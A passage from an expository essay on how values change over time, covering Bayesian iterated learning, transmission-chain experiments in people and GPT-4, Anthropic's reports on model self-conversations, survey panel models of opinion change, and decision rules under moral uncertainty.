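So far the transition probabilities have been assumptions, and the long-run distribution depends on them. In iterated learning, these probabilities come from a theory of how people learn. Each person in the chain learns something from the previous person, who learned it the same way. Children learn language this way, and probably much of their morality too.

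The linguist Simon Kirby introduced the model in 2001 to study how languages change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what happens when every learner follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. In the simplest case, the long-run distribution matches the probabilities the learners assigned before they saw any evidence.

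### Why the chain returns to the prior

Each learner sees some data *d*, such as a set of sentences, settles on a hypothesis *h* about how they were produced, and uses it to produce new data. The next learner sees only the new data, so the hypotheses form a Markov chain.

Suppose all the learners share a prior *P*(*h*), the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing data, and know how likely each hypothesis is to produce any given data, *P*(*d*|*h*). After seeing *d*, a learner's probability for *h* is the posterior,

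*P*(*h*|*d*) = *P*(*d*|*h*)*P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*),

where *P*(*d*) is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The learner still has to settle on one hypothesis. A sampler draws one at random from the posterior, so they adopt a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 70% seven times out of ten. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people often match probabilities like this in learning experiments.

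To show that the prior is stationary, suppose one learner's hypothesis has the distribution *P*(*h*). The data they produce then have the distribution *P*(*d*), so the next learner adopts a particular hypothesis *h*′ with probability

Σ *P*(*h*′|*d*)*P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d*|*h*′)*P*(*h*′) = *P*(*h*′),

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step uses Bayes' rule, which cancels *P*(*d*), and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all the data under *h*′ add up to 1. If the chain is also ergodic, it approaches the prior from every start.

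The first learner's data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner's choice. Griffiths and Kalish also show that the chain is an example of Gibbs sampling, a technique for drawing samples from complicated distributions. The chain alternates between drawing a hypothesis given the data and drawing data given the hypothesis.

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including memory limits and knowledge from other subjects, so a prior need not be inborn. A learner needs a lot of evidence to accept a hypothesis with a low prior.

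### Two rules about promises

Suppose each child infers from one parent's conduct which of two rules about promises is right. The flexible rule lets people break a promise to prevent serious harm, and the strict rule does not. Each child initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to the flexible rule and 0.2 to the strict one. The child then sees the parent deal with one hard case. Parents follow their own rule in such cases 70% of the time.

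If the parent breaks the promise, the child's probability for the flexible rule rises to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.903. If the parent keeps it, the probability falls to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.632. When children sample, the chance that a flexible parent has a strict child is therefore

0.70 × 0.097 + 0.30 × 0.368 ≈ 0.178,

and the chance that a strict parent has a flexible child is

0.30 × 0.903 + 0.70 × 0.632 ≈ 0.713.

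Setting the flows between the two rules equal gives a stationary distribution of 80% flexible and 20% strict, the same as the prior. The chain converges quickly because its second eigenvalue is 1 − 0.178 − 0.713, about 0.109. If the ancestor is strict, the probability of holding the flexible rule is 71% for the children and 79% for the grandchildren.

If parents followed their own rule more reliably, the chain would still converge to the prior, but more slowly. If they followed it perfectly, however, a strict parent would never do anything that a flexible parent would do, so no child would ever switch and both rules would be absorbing.

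### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

A maximizer adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, which gives it the best chance of being right about the parent's rule if the prior is accurate. In the example, the flexible rule is still more likely (0.632) after the parent keeps the promise, so every child in every later generation adopts it. With the same prior and evidence, samplers end up with an 80% and 20% spread, while maximizers end up at a fixed point.

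Maximizing doesn't always produce a fixed point, though. The table shows how the result changes as parents follow their own rule more reliably.

| Parents follow their own rule | Samplers: long-run share flexible | Samplers: generations to get within one point, from a strict ancestor | Maximizers: long-run share flexible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 80% | 2 | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 4 | 86% |
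| 90% | 80% | 7 | 50% |
| 99% | 80% | 71 | 50% |

At 80%, a kept promise leaves the two rules tied, so the maximizers choose at random. At 90%, one observation outweighs the prior, so maximizers adopt whichever rule fits what they saw. Mistakes in both directions are then equally common, so the long-run split is even. Griffiths and Kalish show that this split is the same for a wide range of priors. Here, priors of 0.55 and 0.85 for the flexible rule would both give 50%.

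The split also depends on how often the two rules call for the same action. If they agreed in half of all cases, those cases would give the child no evidence for either rule, and a maximizer would choose the rule with the higher prior. At 90% reliability, the flexible rule's long-run share would then be 92% instead of 50%.

So for maximizers, the long-run distribution depends on details of the evidence that don't affect it for samplers. For larger sets of hypotheses, Griffiths and Kalish give only an approximate result, that the distribution should centre on the hypotheses with the highest prior.

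Extrapolating a person's values would require deciding which kind of learner the person is. It would be odd to call either kind's reasoning mistaken, since both use the evidence correctly and differ only in how they turn a probability into a commitment.

### Chains of people

Experimenters can also run such chains to find out what people's priors are. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes an early example from 1932. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed someone a picture of an owl and asked them to draw it from memory. The next person saw only that drawing and drew it from memory. After 20 rounds, people were drawing a cat.

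A later experiment, which Chazelle and Wang also describe, used points on a graph. The first person saw 20 points scattered around a falling line, *y* = 1 − *x*, and tried to reproduce them from memory. Each later person did the same with the previous person's points. After nine rounds the points lay along the rising line *y* = *x*, and chains that began with randomly placed points ended there too.

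These results fit the theorem, since the starting picture stopped mattering and the chains moved towards something people seem to expect. But they don't show how strong the expectation is. Maximizers in a chain can all end up giving the same answer when each gives it a prior of only 0.8, so an experimenter who assumed they were sampling would wrongly conclude that they were certain of it.

Long chains also need many participants. *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) measured a single step with 512 people and used a model to predict later generations. Participants saw either objects with two competing names or containers holding marbles of two colours, and then had to reproduce what they had seen. Some tracked one object or container, and others tracked six.

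People in Ferdinand and colleagues' study tended to make the mixture more regular by overusing one variant. They did this more with six items than with one, and more with words than with marbles. They were also asked to estimate how often each variant had appeared. The number of items and whether they were words or marbles affected both what people took in and what they produced, but only the changes at the production stage removed variation.

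This matters for values because a chain passes on only what people say and do. Someone could give a minority view some weight but always voice the majority one. The next person would then have no evidence that the first had any doubts.

Ferdinand and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the effect was large after a single step. Adults learned an artificial language in which each noun came with its main determiner (a word like "the") 60% of the time and with other determiners the rest of the time. They used the main determiner about 70% of the time when there were two others, and nearly 90% of the time when there were sixteen.

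Ferdinand and colleagues warn against assuming that the strongest individual bias will always have the largest long-run effect. The maximizers above show one way this assumption can fail, since they reached the same even split despite having very different priors.

### Keeping a chain away from the prior

If every chain of samplers drifts to its prior, no tradition can preserve an unusual idea forever. According to Chazelle and Wang, giving each learner slightly more data than the last can prevent this drift.

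Suppose there are *n* hypotheses and we want to preserve one with prior probability *p*. They prove that each learner will hold it with probability at least 1 − ε if learner number *t* sees

*m* = (4/*d*²) ln(*nt*/(ε*p*))

pieces of data. Here *d* measures how different the hypothesis's data are from those of its closest rival. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to each possible piece of data, then *d*² = 1 − (Σ √(*ab*))².

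In the promise example with 70% reliability, *d*² is 0.16. To preserve the strict rule through every generation with 95% probability, it is enough for the first child to see 133 hard cases, the hundredth 248 and the millionth 478. This number grows logarithmically with the generation, without limit.

With a fixed 133 cases per child, the chance that a strict parent has a flexible child would be at most about 1 in 42,000. The strict rule would then last more than 40,000 generations on average, but the long-run distribution would still be 80% flexible and 20% strict. Lengthening the lessons over the generations keeps the chain from converging to that distribution, because the chance of a switch falls fast enough that the chances add up to less than 5% across all generations. The transition probabilities are then no longer constant, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

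The amount of data in each lesson must grow faster along the chain when the hypotheses form a continuum, because some alternatives are always very close to the one being taught. Chazelle and Wang prove that, in one such case, growth roughly proportional to the learner's place in the chain is enough. If learners choose their teachers at random, logarithmic growth is again about enough.

This method preserves whatever the first teacher believed. It would have preserved the ancient Greeks' enthusiasm for death in battle as well as it preserves anything we now consider an insight. Proponents of extrapolation who dislike drift towards the prior can't just ask for more faithful transmission, because that makes the outcome depend on the starting point instead.

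### Chains of answers from a language model

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the same method on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made its next prediction from that age. Each experiment had 100 chains of 12 rounds. They set the temperature to 1 so that the model would sample its answers instead of always giving the most likely one.

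In another task, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of landing heads. The program then used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. The chains started from chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. By the end, most estimates were close to 0% or 100%, and Zhu and Griffiths found that this resembled the results of chains run with people.

They also checked whether a prior from one of the chains helped to predict answers outside it. For judgements about how strongly one thing causes another, a Bayesian model with the recovered prior had a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a model that treated all strengths as equally likely beforehand. For judgements about how strongly something prevents an effect, the simpler model had a slightly lower error (0.26 compared with 0.27), but its answers correlated less well with GPT-4's. The recovered prior therefore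 seems to capture something real about GPT-4's judgements, but not much.

It is also hard to tell when such chains have converged. The researchers estimate that the film-revenue chains took 11 of their 12 rounds to converge, which leaves little chance to confirm it. They estimate that the coin chains converged after one round, but also describe the chains' distribution as shifting gradually towards the extremes. In the causal task, they checked for convergence with a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects shifts up or down. If they also used it for the coins, it could easily have missed estimates spreading in both directions.

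GPT-4's weights stayed the same throughout these experiments, so every round used the same prior. If developers instead train each new model on the output of the last, the prior can change. Zhu and Griffiths note that such models tend to lose information about rare events, which is called model collapse. A chain of samplers keeps an unlikely hypothesis at its prior probability indefinitely, whereas repeated retraining could eliminate it.

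### Language models in conversation with themselves

Anthropic has run a less structured kind of chain, in which two copies of a model talk to each other with no task. The science magazine Nautilus reported on an early version that used Claude Opus 4 and prompts such as "You have complete freedom". These conversations tended to reach a state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's testing), published in April 2026, Anthropic compared several models. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, varying the wording of an instruction to act freely. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those with Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Opus 4.6 most often discussed how far the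 exchange was a performance (46%), while Mythos Preview most often discussed its uncertainty about its own experience (50%).

The endings also differed. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations in spiritual bliss, with long runs of capitalised affirmations and symbols, but no model from the 4.5 generation onwards ended conversations that way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly finished by exchanging single emoji (66% and 57% of conversations). In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two copies kept discussing why they couldn't end the conversation, coherently but in circles. Anthropic's system cards for the later models Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have no section on such conversations.

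Anthropic calls these endings attractor states. The state of the chain is the full text so far, which never repeats. The endings could still be stable in a looser sense if the models rarely leave this kind of exchange once they have started it. Thirty turns are too few to tell whether they would eventually leave it.

Topics of conversation are not values either. According to Nautilus, Anthropic described the patterns in the early experiment as "preferences that may exist independent from interactions with human users". A preference for talking about something is very weak evidence of what a model would protect or give up in a real decision. Someone who always brings up death may fear it, study it or work in a funeral home. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the differences amount to personalities in any meaningful sense or are only habits of style from training.

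A better test of reflection would give models a set of difficult choices before and after a long conversation about what matters. If copies of a model changed their choices in different ways, the results would give a distribution over values. The figures on topics and emoji show that 200 runs from nearly the same starting point can end in several different ways, but they can't provide such a distribution.

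### From learners to people who reflect

Iterated learning is a good model of moral reflection when people rebuild their views from limited information. Children do this when they infer a parent's principles from a few actions. Adults may do it too when they return to a question after ten years and remember what they concluded but not why. In such cases, the theorem suggests that the original view will fade and that the long-run distribution will reflect what people find easy to believe. This does not settle whether the distribution has any authority.

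The theorem also assumes that each learner has one teacher. Suppose instead that every child in a large community sees ten hard cases, each handled by a different adult, but reasons as if a single person had handled them all. With 70% reliability and the same prior as before, the flexible rule's share settles at about 91%, compared with 80% when all ten cases come from a single parent. Treating the mixture of adults as one person exaggerates the lead of the more popular rule. Most people learn their values from many others, so even a community of samplers may not return to its prior.

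A single person who reflects also differs from a chain of people because they remember. Chazelle and Wang remark that the experiments with owls and lines fail if one person takes the place of every learner. Each learner in a chain of samplers starts again from the prior, whereas a person who remembers the evidence starts from the beliefs they had already reached, so their prior counts only once.

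Memory makes a large difference when new evidence comes in. Suppose that the strict rule is right, and that each fresh experience of a hard case favours it 70% of the time. If every child in the chain has one such experience in addition to watching one parent, 72% of them hold the flexible rule in the long run, down from 80%. Each generation learns something about which rule is right, but most of it is lost because each child sees only one of its parent's actions.

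A single reflector who keeps count of their experiences does much better. If 14 of their first 20 experiences favour the strict rule, which is the expected number, their probability for it rises from 20% to 99.5%. With more experiences it approaches 100% from any prior that didn't rule out the strict rule. Reflection has a fixed point for this person, and even a sampler would almost always adopt the strict rule in the end.

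Communities can get the same benefit if they write down what they have learned and pass on the whole record. This resembles Chazelle and Wang's lengthening lessons, in which the additional data come from the teacher's existing belief and can only preserve a tradition, even a mistaken one. A community's record adds data from new experience, which can correct the tradition's mistakes.

The argument assumes that something makes one of the rules right and tends to produce experiences that favour it. This assumption is reasonable for the mass of an electron but disputed for promises. Suppose instead that experiences favour each rule equally often, but the reflector still believes that one rule is right and that 70% of experiences favour it. The balance of their evidence then follows a random walk, as the count of moral principles did when adding and removing were equally likely.

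This reflector would usually feel sure of the answer. After 10,000 experiences, about 49% of such people would be at least 99% confident in the flexible rule, 47% would be at least 99% confident in the strict one, and 4% would be less sure. Each of them is certain to change sides eventually, but the average time until they do is infinite.

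## Estimating the transitions from records of people's values

Researchers can estimate transition probabilities without a theory of learning by asking the same people the same question several times and counting how often their answers change. Sociologists call such a survey a panel and each round of interviews a wave. But most of the changes that panels record don't last, so a chain fitted to them can give very inaccurate long-run predictions.

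### Counting moves

In 1940, interviewers asked voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to October which party they intended to vote for. In 1954, the statistician T. W. Anderson modelled the answers (Republican, Democrat or "don't know") as a Markov chain, and he restated the method in *Panels and Time Series Analysis* (1976). The estimated probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is the number of people who made that move between two interviews, divided by the number who started in *i*.

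The invented panel below has 400 people and gives the same matrix as the running example. A step is now the time between two interviews, during which a person might hear many arguments or none.

| First wave | W in second wave | R in second wave | U in second wave | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| R | 0 | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| U | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the estimates, including 0.10 for leaving W and 0.05 for leaving R. If *n* people started in a state and a share *p* of them made a particular move, the standard error of that estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For leaving W this is 0.03, so the true probability could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.16. The zeros are uncertain too. If none of 100 people moved straight from W to R, the true probability could be as high as 0.03.

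Anderson describes tests for the assumptions behind the chain. One compares the matrices from different pairs of waves to see whether the probabilities stay constant. Another checks whether, among people who give the same answer now, previous answers help to predict the next one. If the Markov property holds, they shouldn't. A third checks whether different groups of people share one matrix.

A third wave also allows a direct check of the model. Applying the fitted matrix twice predicts that 84 of the 100 people who started in W will be in W in the third wave, including a few who left and came back. If 89 are there instead, the model may be missing something. Real panels usually have more people in their starting state than the model predicts.

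### People who never move

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) used a panel survey in which Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

In a Markov chain, an answer from four years ago should predict today's answer less well than one from two years ago. Converse found that both predicted it equally well. He argued that only two simple mixtures of people could produce this pattern. He dismissed the first as absurd because it required some people to deliberately switch sides at every interview. In the second, some people have perfectly stable opinions and everyone else answers at random. With two sides to choose from, 30% stable and 70% random would produce the observed thirteen in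 twenty people who take the same side in two successive interviews.

This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions a little less well, which Converse attributed to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds.

Converse's model is an extreme case of the mover–stayer model, which Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy published in 1955. As Spilerman (1970) explains in *Extensions of the Mover-Stayer Model*, they were studying workers who moved between industries, and the ordinary Markov chain kept predicting too few people in the industry where they had started. They therefore split the workers into stayers, who never move, and movers, who all follow one transition matrix *M*. If *S* is a diagonal matrix with the share of stayers in each state, the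 matrix for *k* steps is

*P*(*k*) = *S* + (*I* − *S*)*M*ᵏ,

where *I* is the identity matrix. However large *k* becomes, the stayers remain where they began.

Suppose half of all people never change their answer and the other half choose at random between two answers at each wave. Then 75% of answers match from one wave to the next, because everyone in the first group repeats their answer and so does half of the second group. A single chain fitted to everyone will therefore have a 75% chance of staying and a 25% chance of switching. That chain predicts that 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of answers will match after two waves, but the true figure is still 75%. In the long run, the chain implies that people's first answers don't help predict their later ones, although half of the people never change their answer.

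The pooled chain can be wrong about individuals even when it is right about the population. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are stayers, of whom 400 always choose answer A and 100 always choose answer B. The other 500 are movers who split evenly at every wave, so 650 people choose A and 350 choose B each time. The pooled chain correctly predicts that 65% of people will choose A in the long run, but it also gives each person a 65% chance of choosing A, whatever they said at first. For someone who first chose B, the true figure is 36%, because 100 of those 350 people will never choose A and the other 250 each have a 50% chance of choosing it.

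But nobody can observe that a person will never change. Spilerman replaces the two types with a continuous range of people who move at different rates, some extremely slowly. The table compares three models that all match 75% of answers after one wave. The last column shows a version of Spilerman's model in which the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 0.1 and movers choose at random.

| Waves after the first | Half never change | Pooled chain | Continuous range of rates |
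| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% | 73% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% | 66% |
| No limit | 75% | 50% | 50% |

A three-wave panel of 1,000 people could easily rule out the pooled chain, but it would be hard to use it to distinguish the other two models, which predict 73% and 75%. Their long-run predictions are very different, because half the population keeps its starting view forever in one model and everyone eventually loses it in the other.

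People may also turn from movers into stayers. *A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction* (Musta and Vittorietti, 2025) lets the share of stayers change over time. If people become stayers as they age, each view becomes absorbing for the people who settle in it, and where they settle depends partly on where they started.

### Lasting change or return to a baseline

Converse's two types leave out people who have a real opinion but don't always report it the same way. Someone might lean towards W all their life and still give an R answer after reading an upsetting news story. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tested how much of the change in survey answers is temporary in this way.

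They compared two models. Under active updating, each answer starts from the previous one and adds whatever has happened since, so changes tend to last. This is a Markov model. Under settled dispositions, each person has a fixed baseline and their answers vary around it, so changes tend to disappear. To tell the models apart, Kiley and Vaisey predicted the third answer from the first two:

expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer).

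Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable the answers are overall. If people return to a baseline, the two earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer is more informative and φ rises towards 1.

The data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which ran three panels between 2006 and 2014. People in each panel were interviewed three times over four years. Of 183 items on attitudes and behaviour, 75 (about 40%) showed no evidence of updating, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

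One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If all of them had merely been varying around a baseline, about 129 would have given the new answer again in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change. That seems too low, because the 129 already includes some people whose change was lasting. If everyone who changed lastingly kept the new answer and half of the others repeated it by chance, about 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample, changed lastingly. Even so, more than four-fifths of the recorded changes would be temporary.

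There were exceptions, including all six items on gay rights, which showed updating at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. A few subjects, such as whether most people can be trusted, showed evidence of updating only up to the age of 30. Attitudes to legalizing marijuana showed little updating, so the shift in public opinion came mostly from younger people replacing older ones. A society's values can therefore change a great deal even when few of its adults change theirs.

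If people return to fixed baselines, the value state has to include the baseline, just as it had to include a person's original commitments in the computer models of reflective equilibrium. In that case, people with different baselines never approach the same distribution.

But a φ near 0.5 does not establish that baselines are fixed. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, and the effect can be large. Suppose people's real views follow a Markov process with a correlation of 0.95 from one wave to the next, and that these views account for 70% of the variance in recorded answers and noise for the rest. Then φ is about 0.56, well within the range they found for most items. Yet nobody in this process has a fixed baseline, because with two years between waves, the influence of a person's starting view halves every 27 years.

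Noise has the opposite effect on an ordinary chain fitted to two waves. In the same example, the recorded answers have a correlation of only about 0.67 between waves, so in the fitted chain the influence of the starting view would halve in less than four years. Depending on how the analyst treats noise, the same answers can suggest that this influence is permanent or that it fades almost at once.

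### Longer panels

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed the same items with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They treated each item in each panel separately, which gave 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases, updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in all three panels for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result makes sense, since a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

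But four years is a short time to look for lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six longer panels from five countries and fitted a model that gave each person their own starting level and steady trend. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 297 of Lersch's 428 measures supported this model, 112 supported settled dispositions, and none supported active updating. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

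So people do change in lasting ways, but the Markov model of lasting change did worst. Steady trends don't help much with the long run either, because a sloping straight line eventually leaves any scale that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Lersch's model can therefore describe decades of change but has no stationary distribution.

Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, argue that the dispute was mostly about whether any change occurred, and that the useful question is how much. They fitted Lersch's model to 609 items from seven panels and divided the systematic variation in answers into stable differences between people and change within people. Change accounted for 9.4% of this variation for the median item and at most 26% for any item. On more than 80% of the General Social Survey items, change accounted for a smaller share among college graduates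 than among other people.

These figures cover only the years of each panel. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped the last wave from the data, the share due to change generally fell, which suggests that it would rise if the panels continued. We therefore can't tell from a share of 9.4% whether people would eventually forget their starting views.

We can also infer little about individuals from average change. A shift of 0.07 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 7% of people moved by a whole standard deviation and the rest did not change. These two cases imply very different transition matrices. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data to Understand Individual Belief Change*, Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024) use simulations to find how many people could have changed, and by how much, to produce a given set of answers. They urge caution about claims that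 particular individuals changed.

### Random walks and arcs in moral history

Panels cover a few decades at most, so one might look to history for slower changes. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, contrasts two accounts of how a culture's values change. He imagines a culture that rates each of 26 values, such as racial equality or sexual purity, between −1 and +1. The ratings drift without any overall direction on the random-walk account, whereas on the arc-of-history account they tend to move, slowly and with setbacks, towards the morally correct ratings.

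A random walk in values can look like moral progress if we judge it by the values at its latest point. So the fact that most people see progress when they look back at slavery and wars of conquest doesn't rule out a random walk. Suppose each of the 26 ratings goes up or down by 0.02 at random every decade. The typical distance between a culture's values now and its values *n* decades ago is then 0.02 × √(26*n*), which is about 0.5 for 250 years ago and 1.0 for 1,000 years ago. Judging by their current values, the culture's members would see their ancestors getting steadily closer to the truth.

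Tracking many values makes this impression stronger. A walk along a single scale often doubles back, so some distant ancestors would agree with the present by chance. With 26 scales, these chance agreements mostly average out, and the approach looks smooth. Someone from 1,000 years ago who could see the same history would have the opposite illusion, that their descendants were moving steadily away from what is right.

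Schwitzgebel proposes surveying the moral values of many cultures over centuries or millennia, a test that doesn't use present values as the standard. Researchers would look for "magnetic" values, which cultures tend to keep once they have them and return to after straying, and for trends that run in the same direction in different cultures. A random walk should produce neither, apart from temporary trends. Schwitzgebel thinks comparisons between cultures are a better guide than changes within one culture, because those changes may have inertia, so that a trend lasts for centuries before it reverses.

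Finding magnetic values would support the idea that moral change has a long-run distribution, but not that the distribution favours what is right. In the running example, R is magnetic, and if everyone started in W, observers would also see a trend towards R lasting dozens of steps, but nothing in the model makes R correct. Schwitzgebel credits Francois Kammerer with a similar objection, that capitalism might push cultures in one direction for reasons unrelated to morality.

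At this scale too, values may return to a baseline or change lastingly. The essay *Beware Moral Fashion* attributes to the essayist Paul Graham the view that each era distorts a few of its morals at random, as it does its clothes. If so, we can correct our own era's distortions by averaging over other eras. The essay argues instead that moral fashions accumulate, as a random walk through a space without obvious limits. It suggests that famine, disease and war once eliminated cultures whose morals worked badly, and that this pressure has since weakened.

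If Graham is right, moral history has something like a stationary distribution, and averaging over eras is a reasonable way to estimate it. But there may be no such distribution if fashions accumulate without limit, like the count of moral principles that rose and fell with equal probability. A reader of the essay objects that the walk seems to have a direction, roughly towards utilitarianism. This is hard to settle from the historical record because cultures copy each other, so a change that spreads from one culture to twenty is closer to one observation than to twenty.

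### How much small errors matter

Even if a panel did follow an ordinary Markov chain, its long-run distribution would be hard to estimate. In the running example, the ratio of W to R in the long run is

π(W)/π(R) = [*P*(U, W)/*P*(W, U)] ÷ [*P*(U, R)/*P*(R, U)].

Halving the probability of leaving W therefore doubles this ratio. The table shows the effect across the range of probabilities consistent with the data from the invented panel of 400 people.

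| Probability of leaving W | Long-run W | Long-run R | Long-run U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.16 | 21% | 68% | 11% |

At 0.10, R has twice W's share. At 0.05 they tie, and at 0.04 W leads. The other probabilities are also uncertain, and with all the errors combined, the 95% range for the ratio of W to R is about 0.19 to 1.3. So even with a perfect model and no mistakes in the answers, a panel of 400 people would not be enough to determine which view leads in the long run.

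Larger panels help, but precision depends mainly on the number of moves that researchers observe. The relative error in a small exit probability is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of departures observed, so an error of 10% requires about 100 departures. If people leave W with probability 0.002 per wave, as in the earlier example of firmly held views, researchers would need to observe people in W about 50,000 times to see 100 departures. Rare moves are therefore the hardest to measure, and they also have the most effect on the speed of convergence.

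Extrapolating a fitted chain also adds little to a single survey when public opinion is stable. If the same share of people hold each view in both waves, the chain's long-run distribution equals those shares, provided that the chain can reach every state from every other. Such stability seems to be common. Vaisey and Kiley found that a model with no lasting individual change and no change in average answers fitted 83% of their 536 cases acceptably.

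When opinion is changing, the long-run distribution depends on small differences between the numbers of people moving in each direction. The panel then gives more information about where opinion is heading, but only if the same pressures continue.

### Changes of mind that involve no reflection

Extrapolation concerns how people's values would change through reflection, but even a perfect estimate would describe how their answers change in ordinary life. Kiley and Vaisey use "updating" for any move to a new baseline, whether the cause was a better argument, a new job, or friends with different politics. Their highest estimate of φ was for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. Almost all the evidence of lasting change on that item came from the panel in which a new president took office between the first two waves. People may have judged the new president by the same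 standards they had applied to the previous one.

Most of the questions also concern policies, institutions or habits rather than basic values. Some panels measure values more directly. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu followed values in a panel of 10,860 people from 2008 to 2019 and found few differences between cohorts. But such a record doesn't show which changes came from reasoning and which came with age or circumstances.

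Asking people whether they endorse a change would be of limited help, because someone who has moved from W to R will usually say that R is better, just as Carlsmith's altruist would approve of the novel after reading it. Researchers would get better evidence by asking people in advance which influences they would trust, and then recording what led to each change. They could also give some people time, information and opposing arguments, and compare their changes with those of people who got none of these.

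The difference could easily affect the result. Suppose half of the departures from W in the running example happen because people are tired or want to fit in, while every other move follows from an argument they would trust. Removing those departures lowers the probability of leaving W from 0.10 to 0.05 and turns R's two-to-one lead into a tie.

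## Making a choice from a distribution of values

Even if we knew the distribution exactly, we could not decide what to do from it alone. Suppose we have to choose a health policy on behalf of someone whose long-run probabilities are 30% for W, 60% for R and 10% for U. Option A makes treatment compulsory during epidemics, option B permanently bans compulsory treatment, and option C pays people to accept treatment. The invented scores below show how good each option seems to the person in each state, where 0 is the score for leaving things as they are.

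| Option | W (0.3) | R (0.6) | U (0.1) | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| B | −10 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.9 |

B ranks first in the most probable state, but C has the highest average. Philosophers have compared rules for such choices mainly in work on moral uncertainty, where someone has to act without knowing which moral theory is right.

### The likeliest view and the weighted average

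Acting on the most probable state resembles My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the moral theory you find most credible. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that the rule's advice depends on how finely you divide the theories. The same problem arises here if a modeller splits R into three versions, each with a probability of 20%, that differ only on some unrelated question. W is then the most probable state and the rule selects A instead, although nothing about the person has changed.

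We can avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be the person's favourite, which is B at 60% however we divide R. But this rule ignores the size of the scores, so it would still choose B if people in W scored it at −1,000.

The weighted average takes the stakes into account. For C it is 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. MacAskill and colleagues defend the corresponding rule for moral theories, which is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a theory gives for it. In one of their cases, someone doesn't know whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though the person is certain that it isn't the best.

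C's average is also fairly insensitive to errors in the weights. With U's probability at 10%, R's would have to exceed about 74% before B's average overtook C's.

### Lotteries and shares

Another rule is to draw a state at random and choose the option it favours, which gives a 30% chance of A, 60% of B and 10% of C. This seems fair to the less likely states. But the lottery's average score is −2.4 by W's values, 3.6 by R's and 0.5 by U's, so a person in any of the three states would rather have C for certain.

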